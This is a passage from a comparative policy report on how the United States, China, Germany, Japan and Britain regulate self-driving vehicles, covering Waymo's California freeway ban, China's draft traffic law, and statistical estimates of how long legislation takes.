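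Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026 and filed a federal recall in June that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

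California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The restriction covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for deployment and one for testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The company replied that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It also suspended freeway rides in its cities outside California, where the state has no authority. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets.

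The order came six days after the incident, compared with the two and a half years after Cruise. The DMV could act quickly because it already had the power to restrict driving on one type of road. Under the old regulations, it would have had to choose between suspending Waymo's permit and asking for its voluntary cooperation. But the order binds only one company and sets no general standard. California law still has no specific test for how a car must behave at a row of cones, so the DMV must rely on the existing duty to obey the traffic code and its own judgment of whether a company's driving is satisfactory.

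### Why Congress has not legislated

The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and senators introduced a companion bill the same month. According to Stinnesbeck, both would have begun an update of federal vehicle standards and partly barred states from regulating autonomous vehicles. The Senate never voted on the legislation. Several Democratic senators had objected before the Uber crash, so the crash cannot have been the original obstacle, though it did not improve the legislation's chances.

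The central dispute is over preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Companies would rather meet one set of requirements than fifty. Opponents object that Congress would remove state rules before any federal rules existed to replace them. Smith adds that preemption would not bring certainty either. The Supreme Court has reached different results under the 1966 vehicle safety act, though its terms look simple. States may not set different standards for the same aspect of performance, but meeting a federal standard does not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. The Court held that a crash victim could not sue over a missing airbag when federal rules had offered a choice of restraints, but later allowed another victim to sue over a missing shoulder belt when the rules had also offered a choice.

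The other dispute is over lawsuits. Carney (2026), in the opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who earn their living from crashes for holding up safer cars. The lawyers' side objects to forced arbitration, in which contract terms send a customer's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. Smith gives the example of a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign, killing one person and badly injuring another. A jury's verdict against Tesla included $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld it in February 2026. The victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers, whereas a robotaxi passenger is a customer and could be bound by arbitration terms.

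A new SELF DRIVE Act was before the House in February 2026. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, as the UN's Regulation 185 does. It would also preempt state law, as the 2017 bill would have. Smith, whom senators had asked for comments, raised a dozen questions about the drafting. He asked whether a state could still require a driving system to hold the equivalent of a driving licence, and whether it could keep an unroadworthy model off its roads. He also asked why the text never explicitly mentions how a car is operated, which states have always regulated, and warned that the bill could stop states from requiring basic controls that would let a firefighter move a stranded car. Smith opposes preemption and was looking for faults, but a court would eventually have to answer most of these questions. The bill had not become law by early December, and the disagreement over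 it is much the same as in 2017.

Congress has also been under little pressure, because the absence of a statute has not stopped companies from operating. Waymo's cars drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers. Dickinson's view that general law can accommodate new machines fits the companies' experience, at least, better than Marchant's view that a missing statute is a failure. The record is mixed for injured people. Cruise settled with the pedestrian on undisclosed terms, and arbitration clauses may keep passengers out of court. Besides general law, California's permits and Arizona's orders governed the services and covered much of what a federal act would have.

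### The federal plan for rules on behaviour

NHTSA may write federal rules of conduct for automated vehicles without a new statute from Congress. It issued voluntary guidelines for automated driving in 2016 and 2017, and it already has the power to write binding vehicle standards. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, said it would write requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency plans to identify "behavioral competencies" with help from the public and industry, then attach a test to each. Two months later, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first federal safety standards for automated vehicle competency.

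Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no approval authority judges a safety case beforehand, so companies must be able to measure for themselves whether they meet a federal standard. Britain's ten draft principles would be little use in this system. The agency will have to decide what counts as slowing down properly for a school bus or a lane closure, and write that as a pass-or-fail test.

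The same programme removes requirements that assume a human driver. In June NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. Morrison also sees no need for mirrors. This may matter more to companies than any bill, because the agency can grant by regulation some of what they have sought from Congress.

Officials aim to finish the behaviour rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, two and a half years after Morrison's announcement. California took twenty months to get from a first draft to final regulations, and in July the federal agency had not yet asked for comments or published a draft. The date is possible but leaves little room for a lawsuit or a second round of comments. The standard's reach would also be limited. Federal standards generally apply when a vehicle is sold new, as Smith notes in his questions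 on the House bill, but a robotaxi's behaviour changes with each later software update.

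## China: city rules first, national law later

Shenzhen passed a law on self-driving cars in 2022, four years before China's national legislature first debated one. In between, ministries approved the first Level 3 cars and the standards authorities issued a binding technical standard. As of December 2026 the national law is still a draft, so China is a censored case.

How far a company can rely on a Chinese rule depends on the rule's rank. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national laws, and city legislatures pass local regulations, which must conform to those laws. Ministries often issue notices, which generally cannot create permits or penalties. Technical standards form a separate system. Standards marked GB/T are recommendations, but those marked GB are mandatory, and nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails one. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*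 (2026), an unofficial guide on the website Newly Possible, explains this hierarchy and tracks each new instrument. Its compiler used several language models and worked with experts in China to verify the list, but warns that it is not authoritative.

### City laws and the first Level 3 cars

In April 2018 three ministries issued trial rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads. Broader rules replaced them in September 2021 and added "demonstration application", in which test vehicles carry people or goods.

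In 2021, the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the traffic police, published a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a provision on testing, selling and using vehicles with automated functions. The provision did not become law. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), the Standing Committee has made only three limited amendments to the law since 2003, mostly on civil liability and penalties.

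Shenzhen could act before a national law was passed because special economic zones have statutory authority to adapt national laws within their borders. Its regulations took effect on 1 August 2022 and cover road tests, market access, registration, use and liability. Shanghai's Pudong New Area followed in February 2023 with rules for driverless vehicles, and Beijing's regulations took effect in April 2025.

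City laws are little help to a carmaker that wants to sell one model nationwide. Shenzhen keeps a catalogue of approved models, but its registration rules apply only to vehicles used in the city. On 17 November 2023 four ministries therefore launched a national pilot for approving production-ready Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and letting them operate in designated areas. They named nine participating groups in June 2024. On 15 December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models, Changan's Deepal SL03 and a Level 3 version of the Arcfox Alpha S, and special number plates followed later that month. The approvals came 25 months after the pilot's launch and four years after Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot.

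| Who acted | Instrument | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministries | Trial rules for road tests | 2018, replaced in 2021 |
| Shenzhen | City regulations | In force August 2022 |
| Ministries | Pilot for production vehicles | November 2023; first approvals December 2025 |
| Beijing | City regulations | In force April 2025 |
| Standards authorities | GB 44721-2026, safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems | Issued July 2026; in force July 2027 |
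| National legislature | Revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law | First reading August 2026 |

Rules for the sale and everyday use of automated cars began with a local trial, followed by a ministry notice, a standard and finally a statute. Road tests are an exception, because the ministries wrote nationwide rules for them before Shenzhen legislated.

### How a local trial works

Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, requires companies to complete a minimum amount of driving before each new stage of driverless operation. Before a company may test with an empty driver's seat, its type of vehicle generally needs 15,000 km of road tests in the district, which up to five matching vehicles can share. The company then needs 8,000 km of driverless testing before it may carry passengers or goods as a demonstration. Each vehicle must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration before it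 may join a paid pilot. Jiangmen, Jining and Xinjiang also require 240 hours or 1,000 km, but for the earlier move from testing to demonstration.

Distance is easy to check, but 1,000 km of driving is very little evidence of safety because serious crashes are rare. The thresholds can catch a system that fails often, and they limit how quickly an untested one reaches the public.

Many of these rules expire. Xinjiang's measures of September 2026 run for two years, and Shanghai's of October 2026 for five. Changsha, one of the first cities to allow tests, is on version 5.0 of its rules. In October 2026 Jining deleted an article on testing delivery, cleaning and vending vehicles without ordinary number plates. Of the countries compared here, China comes closest to following Collingridge's advice.

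Making rules city by city leads to inconsistency. Pingshan's rules for small driverless vehicles cover street cleaners, but those of Longgang, another district of Shenzhen, do not. Yantai limits such vehicles to 25 km/h in cycle lanes and 40 km/h on the carriageway, whereas Pingshan's general limit is 45 km/h. A manufacturer of delivery robots has to check the rules of each place it enters.

### The 2026 draft of the traffic law

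In May, the Standing Committee put the revision on its agenda for the year, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The State Council, China's central government, submitted the text, and the first reading took place on 25 August. Only nine of the 170 articles concern automated vehicles. The rest cover matters such as drunk driving, abandoned cars, electric bicycles and group exercise in the road. One provision outside the chapter on automated vehicles bars internet platforms from using algorithms to force or condone traffic violations by their workers, according to 法治日报's *道路交通安全法修订草案提请审议* (2026).

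*Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, an unofficial English translation, contains the full chapter. Article 95 separates automated-driving vehicles (Level 3 and above) from driver assistance (Level 2 and below). It ties the automated function to its "design operating conditions", meaning the roads, weather and other conditions it was built for. The ordinary rules apply to a car that has only driver assistance or has its automated function switched off. The distinction matters to many drivers, because 70.5% of passenger vehicles this year have Level 2 assistance, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

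Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that existing law cannot apply directly to automated vehicles because its rules on motor vehicles assume a human driver. In *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, a China Youth Daily article (刘, 2026), Zheng describes the draft as the first national law to recognise such vehicles as legal. Smith reached the opposite conclusion about American law.

Article 96 sets the conditions for road use. The manufacturer or importer can obtain approval for a vehicle only after a qualified testing body finds that it complies with traffic rules. The vehicle must then be registered before it goes on the road (吴 2026, *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*). After that, its automated function may be switched on wherever the design operating conditions hold, and the manufacturer must ensure that it cannot be switched on elsewhere. The testing requirement is stricter than California's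 reliance on the manufacturer's own certification.

Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer answers to the police for traffic violations that happen in automated mode, such as running a red light. The Chinese phrase for this duty, 接受处理, means submitting to being dealt with, as a driver does when settling a ticket with the police. The unofficial translation, "handle the matter", makes it sound as if the company would investigate itself. A manufacturer that blames something else, such as a passenger who interfered with the controls, has to prove it.

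That burden is manageable only if the car keeps records. A mandatory standard on data recording, GB 44497-2024, has applied since January 2026, and Article 98 lets the police obtain the data after a crash. But the chapter sets no penalty for the manufacturer. Article 103 leaves violations to later measures by the Ministry of Public Security, so for now the Chinese rule has the same gap as California's notices of noncompliance.

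Article 97 also leaves open who compensates an injured person. On 7 September, two weeks after the first reading, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance to judges on disputes involving AI. Courts are to decide compensation under the Civil Code and existing traffic law. Victims can sue the producer or seller over a defective vehicle, and judges can order companies to hand over complete driving data. This supports Dickinson's view of general law, although the court had to explain how that law applies.

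Article 99 extends compulsory accident insurance to automated vehicles but does not specify whether the owner or the manufacturer must buy it, and the State Council will decide the details. Article 101 requires the authorities to assess the risks of automated functions and lets them suspend or ban a dangerous system. Under Article 102, manufacturers must train owners, state the operating conditions truthfully and not advertise use outside those conditions. Zheng says that some drivers have trusted assistance systems too much and failed to take over in time, causing serious accidents.

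The chapter treats Level 3 and Level 4 alike, so it contains no special rules for the person in a Level 3 driving seat. Elsewhere the draft bans drivers from making handheld calls and watching videos. The chapter does not make clear whether that ban applies to someone whose car is driving itself. Japan's law covers this for phones and screens, and British law will too.

The revision was still a draft on 21 November 2026, and there was no sign of a second reading by early December. NPC Observer expects it to pass after three readings. In August, NPC Observer predicted that three other bills, then on their second reading, would pass by early 2027. The revision was one reading behind them, so it will probably pass later in 2027.

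### How standards carry the rules of conduct

None of the nine articles mentions a request to take over or a safe stop. Germany put both in its Road Traffic Act, while China leaves them to GB 44721-2026, the first mandatory standard specifically for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

Suppose a Level 3 car nears the end of the motorway stretch it was built for and asks the driver to take over, but the driver has fallen asleep. The draft law ensures only that the driver could not have switched the function on outside its operating conditions. The standard requires a Level 3 system to monitor whether the driver is capable of taking over, so the system should detect a sleeping driver before it makes the request. The recommended 2024 version, which the mandatory standard replaces, already had requirements for "fallback", the engineering term for what happens when the system can no longer continue the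 journey as normal.

Cities still set some of the rules for what a vehicle with nobody on board must do when something goes wrong. Under Shanghai's measures of October 2026, a test vehicle without a safety officer on board must immediately adopt a "minimal-risk strategy" if it develops a fault, leaves its operating conditions or cannot continue driving. A remote safety officer then assists. If the vehicle still cannot move, the company must get staff to the scene within 15 minutes. Jiangmen also requires systems that can bring the vehicle to a minimal-risk state if the radio link fails. The German act covers much the same triggers in a single statute, which is easier to find but harder to amend.

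The standard's general benchmark is a qualified, attentive driver, close to the "careful and competent" driver in the British act. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety management and safety file, then confirm the results with tests on a track, on roads and in simulation. The industry ministry says the standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN's global regulation on automated driving, which the UN adopted five weeks earlier. China combines the UN's safety case with third-party tests.

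Engineers and police face the harder translation in another standard, on testing compliance with traffic rules. It would supply the content of the test that Article 96 requires. Its authors have to decide which of the rules written for people to test and what counts as a pass, the problem that Esterle and colleagues met with "sufficient distance". The draft went out for public comment on 3 September 2026. The project began in January 2026 on an 18-month schedule, and the standard would take effect twelve months after publication:

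January 2026 + 18 months + 12 months = July 2028

If the legislature passes the traffic law in 2027, the statutory test could therefore exist for a year before its mandatory method does. In the meantime, testers might use a voluntary standard for simulated tests that a road safety association published in 2025.

Some draft standards contain rules that human drivers have never needed. A proposal of 20 October 2026 would allow blue-green lamps on vehicles with Level 3 or higher systems. The lamps would have to light up when the system starts driving and go out when it stops, and nobody could switch them by hand. Other road users would then know whether a person or the system was driving.

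The prediction that permission comes well before rules of conduct fits China better than the United States. The ministries opened the national pilot in November 2023, and the binding safety standard followed 32 months later. McGarity's idea of ossification fits China less well, because the detailed rules came first and the delay was in the statute, which took five years to go from the 2021 draft to a first reading.

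### What operators could rely on before the statute

For a company running a service in one city, the local regulation gave the most legal certainty, because it is legislation and, in Shenzhen, covers registration and liability as well as tests. But it applies only within the city. For a carmaker, the approvals of December 2025 mattered more, because a model in the national catalogue has a route to registration outside its home city. Shanghai, for example, requires vehicles in commercial service to be in that catalogue. But the first Level 3 cars may drive themselves only in designated areas, under a pilot that rests on a ministry notice. Only the national law would let a registered car use its automated function wherever its operating conditions are met, and operators of taxis and lorries would probably still need transport licences.

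Companies did not wait for the national law to start testing. Xinhua's report on the first reading said that by August 2026 the authorities had opened more than 57,000 km of roads to testing and demonstration, and vehicles had covered more than 220 million km in tests. That is more than twice the distance Waymo's cars drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Chinese total covers many companies and probably includes a lot of driving with a safety officer on board. It also reflects testing more than ordinary use, which had barely begun at Level 3.

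China tested automated vehicles on a large scale without a national statute, but officials still regard the lack of one as an obstacle to wider use. In September 2026, nine central agencies issued an industry plan that aims for large-scale use of automated vehicles by 2030. The plan calls for changes to the law on road traffic, vehicle approval, road transport, mapping and insurance.

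## The five records measured: how long each step took

The table lists the few dates that can be compared across the German, Japanese, British, Chinese and American histories. The figures in brackets are years since October 2010, when Google announced its self-driving cars. The table dates a statute by the month it became law, and detailed rules by the month they took effect. A rule of conduct counts as enforceable once an authority could approve or reject a vehicle under it. Germany's date for an enforceable rule is therefore January 2021, when UN Regulation 157 made the 2017 act usable.

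| | First statute | First law allowing driverless operation | Detailed rules in force | First enforceable rule of conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | June 2017 (6.7) | July 2021 (10.8) | Level 3: January 2021 (10.3); Level 4: July 2022 (11.7) | January 2021 (10.3) |
| Japan | May 2019 (8.6) | April 2022 (11.5) | Level 3: April 2020 (9.5); Level 4: April 2023 (12.5) | April 2020 (9.5) |
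| United Kingdom | July 2018 (7.8) | May 2024 (13.6) | Passenger permits only: May 2026 (15.6) | none; due in the second half of 2027 |
| China, national | none; first reading August 2026 | none | none; due in July 2027 | none; due in July 2027 |
| United States, federal | none | none | none | none; planned by January 2029 |

Some American states and Chinese cities made rules before their national governments did. Nevada passed its statute in June 2011 (0.7), and Texas has allowed cars with nobody inside since September 2017 (6.9). Shenzhen's regulations took effect in August 2022 (11.8), and Pudong's rules for driverless vehicles in February 2023 (12.3).

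### A survival estimate with five countries

How long does a country take to pass a national law that lets cars drive with nobody inside? Only Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have done so, and their average is

(10.8 + 11.5 + 13.6) / 3 = 12.0 years

This average is too low for all five because it leaves out the two slowest. If China passes its law in 2027, about 17 years after Google's announcement, the average will rise to 13.2 years, even with no change in the other three countries.

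The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, includes countries that have not yet passed a law. Each time a country passes one, the method multiplies the estimated share of countries still waiting by the fraction of the remaining countries that did not pass a law at that moment. If n countries were still waiting and one of them passed a law, that fraction is 1 − 1/n.

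| Years since October 2010 | Event | Still waiting just before | Share still waiting afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.8 | Germany legislates | 5 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 11.5 | Japan legislates | 4 | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 13.6 | United Kingdom legislates | 3 | 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40 |
| 16.2 | December 2026; China and the US have no law | 2 | 0.40 |

The median is 13.6 years, the time at which the share of countries that have not yet legislated falls to one half or below. The mean for all five is at least 13.7 years, calculated as if China and the United States had legislated today. The first average differs from the median by 1.6 years only because it leaves out these two countries.

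No country dropped out of the count before 13.6 years, so the median is the third-shortest of the five lags. It will not change however late China and the United States finish, but it depends heavily on one country, the United Kingdom.

The British date is also the most debatable. All three dates in the calculation are the months when the acts became law, but people could not use the acts immediately. Japan's permits began a year after the Diet's vote, at 12.5 years, and Britain's permits for driverless passenger services began at 15.6. With those dates, and Germany's unchanged, the median is 15.6 years. If Britain's date must instead be the start of its general authorisation procedure, which does not exist yet, Britain becomes a censored case as well. Then the share still waiting never falls below 0.60, and one can say only that the median is more than 16.2 years.

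The data also give no median for rules of conduct, the kind of rule that matters most here. Japan has had an enforceable one since 2020 and Germany since 2021, both only for Level 3 at first, and the other three countries have none at national level.

Counting state and city laws shortens the estimate. If they count, the United States finished no later than 2017 and China in February 2023, no case is censored, and the median is Japan's 11.5 years. However, this comparison favours large federal countries, because the United States has fifty state legislatures and only the fastest one counts.

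Even with agreed dates, five cases say little. Each country has an even chance of being faster than the true median, so if the five were independent, the chance that they all fell on the same side of it would be

2 × (1/2)^5 = 1/16

The range from the shortest lag to the longest therefore has about a 94% chance of including the true median. The shortest lag is 10.8 years, and the longest is unknown but above 16.2 years.

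### Starting the clock at other events

Google's announcement is a convenient but somewhat arbitrary starting point. Researchers who study how laws spread usually start when the first government adopts one, which in this case was Nevada in June 2011. Another possible starting point is Waymo's first paid robotaxi service, in December 2018.

| Clock starts | Germany | Japan | UK | China and US | Median |
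| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2010: Google's announcement | 10.8 | 11.5 | 13.6 | over 16.2 | 13.6 |
| June 2011: Nevada's statute | 10.1 | 10.8 | 12.9 | over 15.5 | 12.9 |
| December 2018: first paid robotaxi service | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | over 8.0 | 5.5 |

Moving a start date that all five countries share changes each country's total by the same number of years. The countries stay in the same order, and Britain always finishes about three years after Germany, but the median can vary widely with the start date chosen. A forecaster who applies the median to another technology therefore has to find an equivalent starting event for that technology.

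Measuring from each country's own first bill avoids this problem. For driverless operation, Japan took one month to go from bill to law, Germany five and the United Kingdom six. In the United States, the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, so the American lag is at least 111 months. China's government submitted its bill in August 2026, so its lag is at least three months.

After Japan legislates, 0.80 of the countries are still waiting. China leaves the calculation at three months, because nobody knows what it will do next, and three countries remain. Germany's law reduces the share still waiting to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53, and Britain's reduces it to 0.53 × 1/2 = 0.27. The median wait is six months, and it stays the same if China's wait is counted from the police ministry's draft of March 2021 instead.

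One can also measure each lag from the country's first driverless service, but some lags are then negative and others positive. Germany's act took effect 16 months before the country's first approval, which was for self-parking cars in a garage, and Japan's Diet voted 13 months before carts in Eiheiji began running without a driver. Britain passed its act two and a half years ago and still has no driverless taxi service. In the United States, driverless taxis have carried passengers since 2020 without a federal statute, and Chinese cities let companies run paid driverless pilots before the national legislature had a bill. A median of these lags would be meaningless. In Germany and Japan, where services have to wait for the law, the start of service is also useless for predicting when the law will pass.

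### From bill to usable rules

Most of the wait comes before there is a bill, whichever starting date is used. From October 2010 to the first usable Level 4 rules, Germany spent 88% of the time without a bill, Japan 91% and the United Kingdom 84%. Counting from December 2018, the shares are 61%, 75% and 66%. This fits poorly with McGarity's theory of ossification, which puts most of the delay after the statute. These countries did have delay after the statute, but it was shorter than the time their governments took to decide what they wanted.

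The delay after a statute is also easier to measure, because its start and end both have official dates. The five records contain at least eleven such delays, listed here in whole calendar months.

| Statute | Became law | First usable rules | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada, testing | June 2011 | March 2012 | 9 |
| Japan, Level 3 | May 2019 | April 2020 | 11 |
| Texas, state authorisation | June 2025 | May 2026 | 11 |
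| Germany, Level 4 | July 2021 | July 2022 | 12 |
| Japan, Level 4 | April 2022 | April 2023 | 12 |
| California, notices to companies | September 2024 | July 2026 | 22 |
| California, testing | September 2012 | September 2014 | 24 |
| UK, passenger permits | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 |
| UK, authorisation | May 2024 | none by December 2026 | over 31 |
| UK, insurance | July 2018 | April 2021 | 33 |
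| Germany, Level 3 | June 2017 | January 2021 | 43 |

The median is 22 months. The ten finished cases average 20 months, so the one unfinished case matters little. Changing one or two of the dates would still leave the median between one and two years.

Nevada was fast because it had few rules to write, and Japan because its ministries had prepared their scheme alongside the bill. Germany's Level 3 act was the slowest case because it had to wait for a United Nations standard, and Britain's authorisation rules are partly waiting for the United Nations too. When a statute relies on another body's standard, its timing depends on that body. China does not fit the table, because its binding standard came before the statute.

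This section pairs California's 2012 statute with the state's testing rules, which came before its rules for driverless cars. The driverless rules took effect in April 2018, 67 months after the statute, so a forecast of that later stage should use 67 months.

### Fifty states instead of five countries

The American states are a larger sample. All fifty have been free to legislate since 2010, so the share still waiting is the share without a law. But published counts measure different things.

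Coverager's *Driverless Vehicles Enacted Legislation* and Low (2018) count states that have passed any legislation related to autonomous vehicles. *Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, by the Montana legislative researchers Nowakowski and Henneman, cites a tally that also includes governors' actions. In *State Laws for Autonomous Vehicle Safety, Equity, and Insurance*, Ehsani, Hellinger and colleagues (2022) looked for laws on those three subjects and found that most of the states they identified had only one or two. In *The Future of AI Is in the States*, Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023) counted states that had authorised tests on public roads. The headline figure in RealClearPolicy's *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws* (2024), an article by the industry's trade association, is a separate total.

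| Date | Source | States | Share without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Coverager | 15 | 70% |
| June 2018 | Low | 22 | 56% |
| Late 2021 | Nowakowski and Henneman | 29 | 42% |
| 2022 | Ehsani and colleagues | 30 | 40% |
| 2023 | Mallinson and colleagues | 18 | 64% |
| May 2024 | RealClearPolicy | 25 | 50% |

The number of states with a law cannot have fallen from 30 to 18 in a year. The median state passed its first legislation of any kind between 2018 and 2021, eight to eleven years after Google's announcement. Fewer than half the states had permitted testing after almost thirteen years, so that step had no median yet. The trade association's count reaches half the states in May 2024, at 13.6 years. This equals the national median by coincidence, because the count dates from the same month as Britain's act.

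Coverager and Low both list Virginia among the states that have legislated, but it still had no specific law on testing or deployment in November 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Arlington wants a say as Virginia lawmakers weigh rules for self-driving cars* (2026). A legislative work group had voted in August to recommend a phased pilot for commercial operators under the state's motor vehicle department. Virginia is therefore either a finished case or one censored at more than sixteen years, depending on how a dataset defines legislation.

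The District of Columbia is similar. It had approved a law on autonomous vehicles by early 2014, but the law required a driver in the seat. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the District's transport department, reports that several companies are testing there and intend to start services once the law allows. More than twelve years after its first law, the District still had no law allowing those services. MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* avoids the problem by mapping states that authorise deployment separately from those that authorise only testing.

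The six-month median for national bills would be a poor guide to American legislatures. In Germany, Japan and Britain, a government that submits a bill can usually get it passed, so a bill is a strong sign that a law will follow within months. In American legislatures, any member can introduce a bill. Coverager reports that at least 41 states had considered legislation since 2012 and only 15 had passed any. In 2025, legislators in 25 states introduced 67 bills, and four of those states enacted one, as did the District of Columbia, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

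### Which kinds of rule come first

The first step is usually to permit testing or use. Nevada allowed tests before it regulated anything else, Germany allowed Level 3 driving before any standard existed for it, and China's ministries opened public roads to tests in 2018. British officials had concluded that tests were already legal, so Britain's first statute instead settled who pays after a crash.

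American states often introduced insurance requirements at the same time as they permitted autonomous vehicles. California's 2012 rules required both a permit and liability cover before tests, according to Mallinson and colleagues. Some early provisions relaxed existing rules of conduct. Alabama exempts lorries that drive in a close convoy for research from tickets for following too closely, and Florida lets the operator of an autonomous car use a handheld device. Only five states had dealt with the privacy of vehicle data by 2023, compared with 18 that had authorised tests.

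The general duty to obey traffic law arrives with permission or soon after. Rules written specifically for machines take longer, and the wait varies a lot:

- In Germany, the Level 3 act was 3.6 years old when the UN's following distances took effect.
- In China, the mandatory standard will take effect 3.6 years after the ministries opened their pilot for production vehicles.
- In California, the rule on leaving a closed emergency area came eight years after the state first allowed driverless cars.
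- In the German and Japanese laws for Level 4, the wait was zero, because legislators put the duty to stop safely into the same act as the permission.

Bennett Moses's classification suggests that permission comes well before rules of conduct. This fits the first round of laws better than the second. By the time Germany and Japan turned to driverless vehicles, they had already legislated once and had UN criteria to work from. Germany's second statute came 49 months after its first, Japan's 35 months after, and Britain's 70 months after.

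Penalties tend to come last, as in California and China. This stage may matter most to a company, but the five records contain too few finished cases to measure how long it takes.

### What studies of adoption have found

Political scientists have studied how laws spread among American states for decades, mostly with event history analysis. The data contain one row per state per year. The outcome is 0 while the state has no law and 1 in the year it adopts one, after which the state leaves the data. A regression then estimates how a state's characteristics, or its neighbours' decisions, change the chance of adoption in a given year. The method handles censored cases properly because a state that never acts contributes a row with outcome 0 for every year.

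The closest comparison in traffic law is *Diffusion of Impaired Driving Laws Among U.S. States* (2015), which covers seven kinds of law between 1980 and 2010. The strongest predictors of a state's first such law were a large share of young drivers and a neighbouring state with a similar law. For later laws, the predictors included neighbouring states' laws and the state's own earlier legislation. States that already had alcohol laws were less likely to adopt a first impaired-driving law, which suggests that legislators treated the two kinds of law as substitutes.

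The vehicle record fits the effect of earlier legislation, since Germany, Japan and Britain all passed a statute on automated driving before the one that allowed driverless vehicles. Substitution may help explain why Congress has not acted, since state permits already cover much of what a federal law would do. The result on young drivers applies less well, because drunk driving was already killing people when legislators acted, whereas Nevada legislated before there was a product to cause harm.

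*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) deals directly with self-driving cars, using interviews and an analysis of pairs of states. In this kind of analysis, each row is a pair of states in a given year, and the outcome is 1 if the second state's policy moves towards the first's. Researchers can then study copying itself instead of inferring it from the dates. The study found substantial evidence that states learned from one another, and that intergovernmental organisations and private companies helped them do so.

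This matches the Nevada hearing, where a Google representative explained the bill to legislators. It also suggests why laws come in waves. If the same companies and associations bring similar proposals to many legislatures, the date of a law depends on both when the proposal arrives and how quickly the legislature works.

*Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024) predicts whether, rather than when, a state's law makes a human backup driver optional. It used data from 48 states to train and test ten kinds of model. The most useful predictors included Democratic electoral votes per person, port traffic, population density, road deaths and the needs of transit agencies. However, the study began with 55 candidate variables, more than it had states. It removed overlapping variables and tested its models on states held out of training, but with so few cases a variable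 can still look important by chance. It also describes an earlier panel study by Alnajjar and colleagues, covering 2011 to 2018, in which places with more road deaths were less likely to allow tests. If that is right, road deaths can delay permission for self-driving cars, even though companies present the cars as a way to reduce them.

Mallinson and Jansa (2025) give the best reason to distrust early results in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*. They took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and simulated studying each one while it was still spreading. They ran a regression on the first few years of adoptions, then reran it, adding a year of data each time until they had used it all.

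With fewer than about 20 adoptions, the estimated influence of neighbouring states varied substantially from one run to the next and sometimes changed sign. Only 22 of the 83 policies showed a statistically significant effect of neighbours in any run, so the strong result for impaired driving may be unusual. Some estimates kept gaining and losing statistical significance even after 40 states had adopted. Mallinson and a colleague found in 2018 that medical marijuana laws spread among ideologically similar states, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the analysis with more years of data.

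By this standard, three national driverless laws are far too few to show what speeds up legislation. There are enough state laws only under the broad definitions, which group Virginia with Texas. Individual cases can still contradict theories of legal lag, as the wait before the first bill contradicted the ossification theory. But nobody can yet estimate how much a given factor, such as a federal system or a large car industry, lengthens the wait.

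### Countries that copied one another

The five countries were far from independent, because they helped write the same UN rules or relied on them. The 94% range calculated earlier assumed that they were independent.

A standard formula gives an idea of the loss. If r is the correlation between any two countries' lags, n countries carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

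n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The correlation between the countries, r, is unknown. If r were 0.5, the five countries would count as about 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1.7 independent cases. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the range from 10.8 to over 16.2 years suggests. A single event, such as a delay at the UN, could also hold up several countries at once.

The choice of countries is also a problem, because these five are in the sample either for writing a lot of law on self-driving vehicles or for having companies that build them. Mallinson and Jansa describe the same bias in their field, where most studies choose policies that many states adopted. If the sample included one more country with no driverless law, three of six would have legislated and the median would stay at 13.6 years. With two more, there would be no median, because only three of seven would have legislated.

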